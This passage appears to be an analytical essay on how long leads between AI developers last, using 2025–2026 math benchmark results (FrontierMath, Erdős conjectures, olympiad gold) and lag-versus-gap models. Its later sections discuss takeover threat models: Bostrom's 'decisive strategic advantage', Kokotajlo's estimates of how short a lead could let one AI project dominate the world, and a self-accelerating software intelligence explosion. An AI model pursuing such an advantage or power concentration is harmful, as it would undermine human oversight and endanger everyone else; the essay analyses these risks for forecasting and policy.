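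Many of these leads were too small to mean much. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.3 Codex by 0.7 points, but each model's uncertainty range was more than ten points wide. If Epoch AI had applied the 5% rule it uses for open models, several of the changes would probably have counted as ties. The count shows that no company stayed clearly ahead for long, but it overstates how often one company overtook another.

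An overall score can also hide a lead in one subject. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index in September 2026 with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164.

### Who led on harder mathematics

Gaps between the leading developers lasted longer on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest problems, than on the olympiad. In January 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 31% of the problems, compared with the previous best of 19% by Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10%.

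OpenAI soon lost this lead to Anthropic, which went from far behind to first in about half a year. By mid-June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which scored 88% on a revised version of the set. GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, The Decoder reported.

OpenAI regained the lead in September. OpenAI's own table, as reproduced by the software company Vellum, lists scores of 97.6% for Astra and 87.8% for Fable 5.1. These percentages match 40 and 36 correct answers out of 41, so the lead may have been only four problems. Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got a perfect score in a run by Epoch AI, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. Other developers can still match that score, but the test can no longer measure how far ahead OpenAI is.

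Our World in Data notes that OpenAI has exclusive access to some FrontierMath problems. This makes comparisons with other companies less reliable, but Fable 5 still overtook GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI's newer test leaves much more room for scores to rise. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes its 68 conjectures, all of which were open in August 2026. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed hundreds of problems, many of which remain unsolved. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on these problems, chose the ones he considered most difficult and interesting. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours, and no internet access.

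Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first results. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Sol and Fable 5 had already scored nearly perfectly on the 2026 olympiad in Cline's test.

The evidence that Astra can solve these two problems is fairly strong, even though a lead of two to none could arise by chance. Epoch AI ran Astra again on both problems, and it solved them every time, in ten attempts altogether. The evidence that the other models can't solve them is weaker, because each had only one attempt and the budget was tight. Astra had used $218 and $247 of the $300 allowed, so a model that needed 50% more computation would have scored zero.

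With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more of the problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Epoch AI did not report giving the other models similar extra attempts, so these three solutions show what Astra can do but not how far ahead it is.

The test measures skill in Lean as well as mathematical ability. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary prose, but the Lean version that others wrote later ran to 1.2 million lines. A model might find a proof of one of the 68 conjectures but run out of money before formalising it.

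By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month, which suggests that OpenAI had extended its lead. However, the total includes solutions found with any budget and by any method, so it doesn't show whether another developer's model had matched Astra under the original rules.

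### Results at the research frontier

OpenAI has had less of a lead in solving well-known open problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, by the Stanford mathematician Shurui Liu (2026), lists results from both OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Days later Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

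In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps. OpenAI followed in August with results on ten open problems. Later that month, Alpöge and two colleagues announced that, with Claude's help, they had found the first known Hadamard matrices, a kind of grid of 1s and −1s, in twelve sizes.

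These announcements are hard to convert into lags because the companies mostly worked on different problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that without tests of several models on the same problems, nobody knows when a model could first solve one. Anthropic might have been able to solve some of OpenAI's problems months earlier but never tried.

One of OpenAI's August results was a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a long-standing question in algebra. Ryan Fedasiuk soon claimed, in a post that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had also proved this in their ordinary chat interfaces. If Fedasiuk is right, models already on sale had more of this ability than OpenAI's announcement suggested. But anyone who tried the problem after 1 August knew that a proof existed and which way the answer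 went, information that OpenAI's model did not have.

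## What a short lag can show about the durability of a lead

OpenAI and Google reached olympiad gold in July 2025, and by late November DeepSeek had matched the score and released the model for anyone to download. Gold is near the top of what people can do in contest mathematics. These dates might suggest that when a developer gets near the top of a human skill range, others will match it within months, but that may be too general a lesson to draw from them.

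The dates alone do not support this conclusion. The argument also depends on three assumptions that are open to doubt: that the followers matched the leaders' ability and not just their score, that lags will stay short as AI improves, and that other skills spread roughly as contest mathematics did.

### A constant lag with a growing gap

Suppose a leader and a follower both gain 15 points a year on some capability index, and the follower is four months behind. Four months is a third of a year, so the leader is always 5 points ahead. The follower reaches each level four months after the leader but never closes the gap. As long as both improve at the same steady rate, the gap equals that rate multiplied by the lag.

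Suppose progress doubles to 30 points a year. If the follower speeds up four months after the leader, the lag stays at four months but the gap grows to 10 points. If a published discovery speeds up both developers on the same day, the gap stays at 5 points and the lag falls to two months. If only the leader speeds up, both the lag and the gap grow.

| Who doubles their rate of progress | Gap a year later | Lag a year later |
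|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 points | 4 months |
| The leader, then the follower four months later | 10 points | 4 months |
| Both on the same day | 5 points | 2 months |
| Only the leader | 20 points | 8 months |

The eight months in the last row understate how far behind the follower is, because observers can measure a lag only at a level the follower has already reached. After a year, this follower reaches a level that the leader passed eight months earlier, but it needs another 16 months to reach the leader's current level. DeepSeek's lag of 131 days likewise applies to one level, five solved problems on the 2025 paper, and doesn't show how long DeepSeek would have needed to match whatever OpenAI could do by November.

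### The maximum score and the exam date

Scores on an exam with a maximum can't show the gap between two developers once both reach that maximum. Suppose a weak contestant and a perfect paper are 15 points apart on the index, and both developers gain 15 points a year. The leader enters this range in January and has a perfect score a year later. The follower enters in May and has a perfect score the following May. From then on, both score 42 out of 42 even though the leader is still 5 points ahead, and they would also tie if the leader were 50 points ahead.

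Something like this probably happened in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were already so close to the full 42 points that an olympiad could hardly have separated them from GPT-6 Astra, even though Astra did better on the Erdős conjectures. In 2025 the practical maximum was 35, because all the leading systems failed Problem 6.

A yearly exam also distorts the lag. Suppose only official scores on each July's new exam count. If the leader becomes able to win gold in August and the follower the next June, both first show it that July, and a ten-month lag appears as zero. If the leader is ready in June and the follower in August, a two-month lag appears as a year.

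If the true lag is four months, and the leader is equally likely to be ready at any time of year, a yearly exam has a one in three chance of falling between the date the leader is ready and the date the follower is. The record will then show a lag of twelve months in a third of cases and zero in the rest. These average out to four months, so yearly exams would give a fair estimate over dozens of cases, but a single case is weak evidence of the true lag. Developers can avoid the wait by testing on old papers, as DeepSeek did, but then the problems are no longer new.

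Developers may also hurry to be ready for a famous exam, and the organisers' requests about publication push the announcements closer together. The choice of problems can also shorten the lag. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that four solved problems are sometimes enough for gold, and that some problems students find hard are easy for a machine. A developer that tries every year is therefore fairly likely to get an exam that suits its system. Such an exam can allow several developers to reach gold at once, even if they differ a good deal in ability. The 2025 exam, with five moderate problems, may have had this effect.

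### What a few months could be worth

Whether a short lead matters depends on what its holder can do with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book on superintelligence, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. It means an advantage, in technology and otherwise, large enough to let its holder take over the world. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the relevant chapter, gives his core argument that a project that develops strong superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) months before its rivals may have enough time to stop them from ever catching up. If that is right, a follower four months behind may be too late to catch up.

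Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, estimated how long a lead would have to be to give a decisive advantage. He argued that a great power of the industrial era could have conquered the world if it had been 30 years ahead. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed shrinks to between 3 and 0.3 years. He put the chance that a single AI project would get such an advantage at 30% or more, even if progress is gradual and many projects contribute.

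DeepSeek's lag of 131 days (0.36 years) could be unimportant or decisive, depending on how fast AI progress is. On Kokotajlo's conversion, the lag equals 3.6 industrial-era years if progress is 10 times faster and 36 years if it is 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, which shrinks when everyone speeds up. If a project has 100 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals find 100 ideas a year, the project is a year ahead. If the rivals find 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas put it only about five weeks ahead.

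He compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public research is like a wind behind both cars, and if it provides most of the acceleration, the three-second gap shrinks. To stay far ahead in time, the leader has to produce much of the field's progress itself. Kokotajlo guessed that doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage.

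Tom Davidson asked whether the power to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and thought there was probably a better model along those lines. If Davidson's suggestion is right, the capability gap matters more than the lag, which is what the dates of olympiad medals measure.

The disagreement stems from differing views of how smoothly capability turns into power. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated Christiano's claim that before anyone can train a really powerful AI, someone else can train a slightly worse one. Christiano expected the slightly worse one to be nearly as useful. He also expected developers to be competing in a crowded industry with trillions of dollars of research behind it, so that one developer would be unlikely to surprise the rest.

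Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied that a system with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the effect. One of his examples is a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction dies out, shrinking to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times as large, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations. A follower just below such a threshold would score close to the leader on any index but have far less power.

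Christiano had also put the chance that an AI could win olympiad gold by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky had put it at 16% or more. According to a comment under Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question settled as "yes", with his agreement. Christiano had written in advance that such a result might raise his probability of a hard takeoff (a very fast transition to powerful AI) from 30% to 50%, but that he would change his mind less if the system failed the hardest problem, as the gold-medal systems of 2025 did.

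Christiano also said that the result would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. This seems right, and it suggests another explanation for the short lags. The first large investments in a neglected field can produce a large jump, and several developers who invest at about the same time will all make that jump. The short lags between them are then little evidence of how long lags would be in a field where everyone has been spending heavily for years.

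### Reasons to expect short leads

One reason to expect short leads is that the range of human ability may be narrow compared with the pace of AI progress. Yudkowsky has argued that the least and most intelligent people are close together on the full scale of possible minds. If so, an AI would pass quickly from poor to outstanding human performance, and a follower would soon do the same.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues the opposite. It notes that a third of the entrants in one Putnam competition scored nothing while someone scored 100, although these were students who had chosen to sit a hard exam. AI also took a long time to cross the human range in most of the cases that the organisation has studied:

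- **Chess** took around 50 years from beginner to superhuman level, in a later estimate by AI Impacts.
- **Go** took over 30 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).
- **StarCraft**, a strategy video game, took about 20 years from beginner to high professional level.
- **Image classification** took only three years from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports.

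Most of these cases are games, and the long times are for crossing the whole range of human ability, including the lower part. AI can cross the top part much faster. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs went from never having won a professional game to beating one of the world's best players within six months. Contest mathematics looks more like the Go example, since commercially available models went from below a bronze-medal score to a nearly perfect score on a comparable exam in about eight months.

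But a narrow range does not by itself make leads short. The leader soon passes the top of the range, where human exams can't measure further progress. In the example with the 15-point range, if both developers improved twice as fast and the lag stayed at four months, each would cross the range in six months instead of twelve. The gap in points would be twice as large, but the tie at 42 points would still arrive sooner.

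Publication is a better reason to doubt that a lead will last. Kokotajlo compares research that everyone can read to a wind, and for later developers much of that research was DeepSeek's weights and methods. The effect depends on developers continuing to publish, and OpenAI and Google had already withheld most of what a rival would have wanted to know.

Catching up also takes less computation than leading. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less training computation than any earlier one. The requirement fell 16-fold or about 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, depending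 on how one averages the lines. Earlier research had found a fall of about 3-fold a year, but only for pre-training. MIRI's overall forecast for the next year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

If the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls 20-fold a year, a developer four months behind needs about 37% of the leader's training computation to reach the same level, and one a year behind needs 5%. If it falls 3-fold a year, they need 69% and 33%.

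These estimates are shaky. The longer version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives rates for single scores that range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. Some of the high rates come from inefficient early models. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one score, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less computation, though nobody had improved training that much in a week. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that such models accounted for the whole result. He withdrew the objection after a new calculation without Grok 3 and another inefficient model still gave 16-fold or 44-fold, but he still considered the method unreliable.

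Shah also thinks the figures are too high as a measure of catching up, partly because developers tune later models more closely to the benchmarks, but he agrees that 3-fold is too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

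MIRI's figures are also hard to apply to olympiads because they leave out the computation a model uses while it answers, which small open models such as SU-01 relied on to win their medals. The figures are better evidence of who can follow than of how soon. If gold cost almost nothing to reproduce after four months, dozens of developers might reproduce it, but the leader would still have had a four-month lead.

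### Reasons to expect durable leads

A leader can keep its best model private. Yudkowsky expected the most advanced AI to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale, as OpenAI's gold-medal model was. A follower that matches the best product may therefore still be well behind the best prototype. However, followers have unreleased models too, so comparing a follower's product with the leader's prototype exaggerates the lag.

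Holding models back also costs money. Kokotajlo thought a leading project could rely on funding from its investors or parent company for about five years, since by his account DeepMind had been losing roughly a billion dollars a year. But in his later review, he lists the risk that a company that sells nothing may lose out to rivals that sell products.

Computing power could protect a leader for longer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents a study of past improvements in AI algorithms by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest improvements took a lot of computation to develop and test. Developers could not simply work them out on small models and then scale them up. If this remains true, the developers with the most chips will make most of the big discoveries. But a follower does not have to repeat a discovery once someone has published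 it or built it into a downloadable model. SU-01 was cheap to train because DeepSeek had already trained its teacher and its judge.

Secrecy matters more if discoveries take a lot of resources. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would not become 10 or 100 times faster just because research did, since the people and institutions involved would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, but its first bomb still came four years after the American one. Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail* argues that the United States' lead over China depends on secrecy, and that China can become competitive unless American laboratories greatly improve their security.

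The olympiad is a weak test of how well secrecy protects a lead. Other developers reached gold without the leaders' secrets, but ByteDance and Harmonic had worked in parallel with the leaders, and DeepSeek could draw on years of public research into reasoning models. Secrets about less familiar methods might last longer. Britain failed to stop its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad, though Kokotajlo thinks a single company can guard its ideas better than a whole economy can.

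A leader can also make distillation harder by refusing to serve its rivals. MIRI's longer post mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. Such limits would have made little difference to the small olympiad models, because their teachers for proofs were DeepSeek's open models, and no one can withdraw weights that others have already downloaded. The limits would matter more to a developer trying to surpass the best open model. If open models are four months behind the leader, a developer that learns only from them starts four months behind too.

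The most serious reason to expect durable leads is that AI may speed up its owner's research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a loop in which AI improves the software behind AI, and the improved AI then does this work faster, without any new hardware. If the leader keeps this AI to itself, the last row of the table applies. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* warns that rapid progress driven by software would raise the risk of one government or laboratory gaining a decisive advantage. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes an extreme version in which China is six months ahead of the United States one evening and has fusion power, nanotechnology and starships the next morning.

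That essay expresses doubt that this will happen with current AI, because computing power is so often the limit. The Chicago study supports this doubt, since a thousand automated researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips if the largest improvements need large experiments. A follower may also automate its own research a few months later, in which case the gap grows but the lag stays the same. A constant lag is not reassuring, however, if the leader's power comes from the gap.

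The olympiad results cannot settle whether a lead will last, because they show only how long followers took to reach a fixed level that the leaders had reached by July 2025. Even if a leader's research had sped up sharply in August, DeepSeek could still have matched the July score on the same day in November that it actually did.

### How far contest mathematics resembles other skills

Contest mathematics is unusually easy for followers to catch up in. Students and teachers have posted tens of thousands of problems with solutions, and everyone knows what a good result looks like. A computer can check a short answer or a Lean proof, and a failed attempt wastes only computation, so a follower can practise without customers or a laboratory.

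Developers also have little reason to keep their olympiad methods secret, since hardly anyone will pay for olympiad solutions. A method for discovering drugs or writing software is worth more as a secret, but a valuable skill also attracts more competitors, who may find the method independently. Christiano expected heavy investment in economically important areas for this reason, and he regarded theorem proving as relatively unimportant to the economy.

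The case extends somewhat beyond problems with an answer key, because DeepSeek trained a verifier for natural-language proofs without one. The ability to do other work that experts can judge but no simple program can check, such as legal argument or experimental design, might spread in the same way, though training a verifier for it would be harder. Mathematicians almost always agree on whether a proof is correct, but experts in other fields may disagree about what good work is, and a verifier trained on their scores would learn their disagreements too.

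Reliable checking does not guarantee a short lag. An attempt to break into a computer system either works or fails, much like a Lean proof, but open models still lagged by up to seven months in AISI's tests. The lag was longest on attacks that take many steps, whereas an olympiad problem is difficult but self-contained.

Followers are likely to take longer to catch up where an AI has to practice in the real world. A company that wants its AI to run factories or treat patients needs records that nobody has posted online, and each trial may take weeks. The leader also collects more data as its product gains users, as Kokotajlo notes. None of the olympiad followers faced these obstacles.

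Research mathematics is much closer to the olympiad, but even there followers lose some of their advantages. A model can still practice proving an olympiad problem long after its solution is public. But once an open conjecture has been proved, it can no longer test whether a system can find something new, because a follower that proves it later may have had the leader's proof to learn from.
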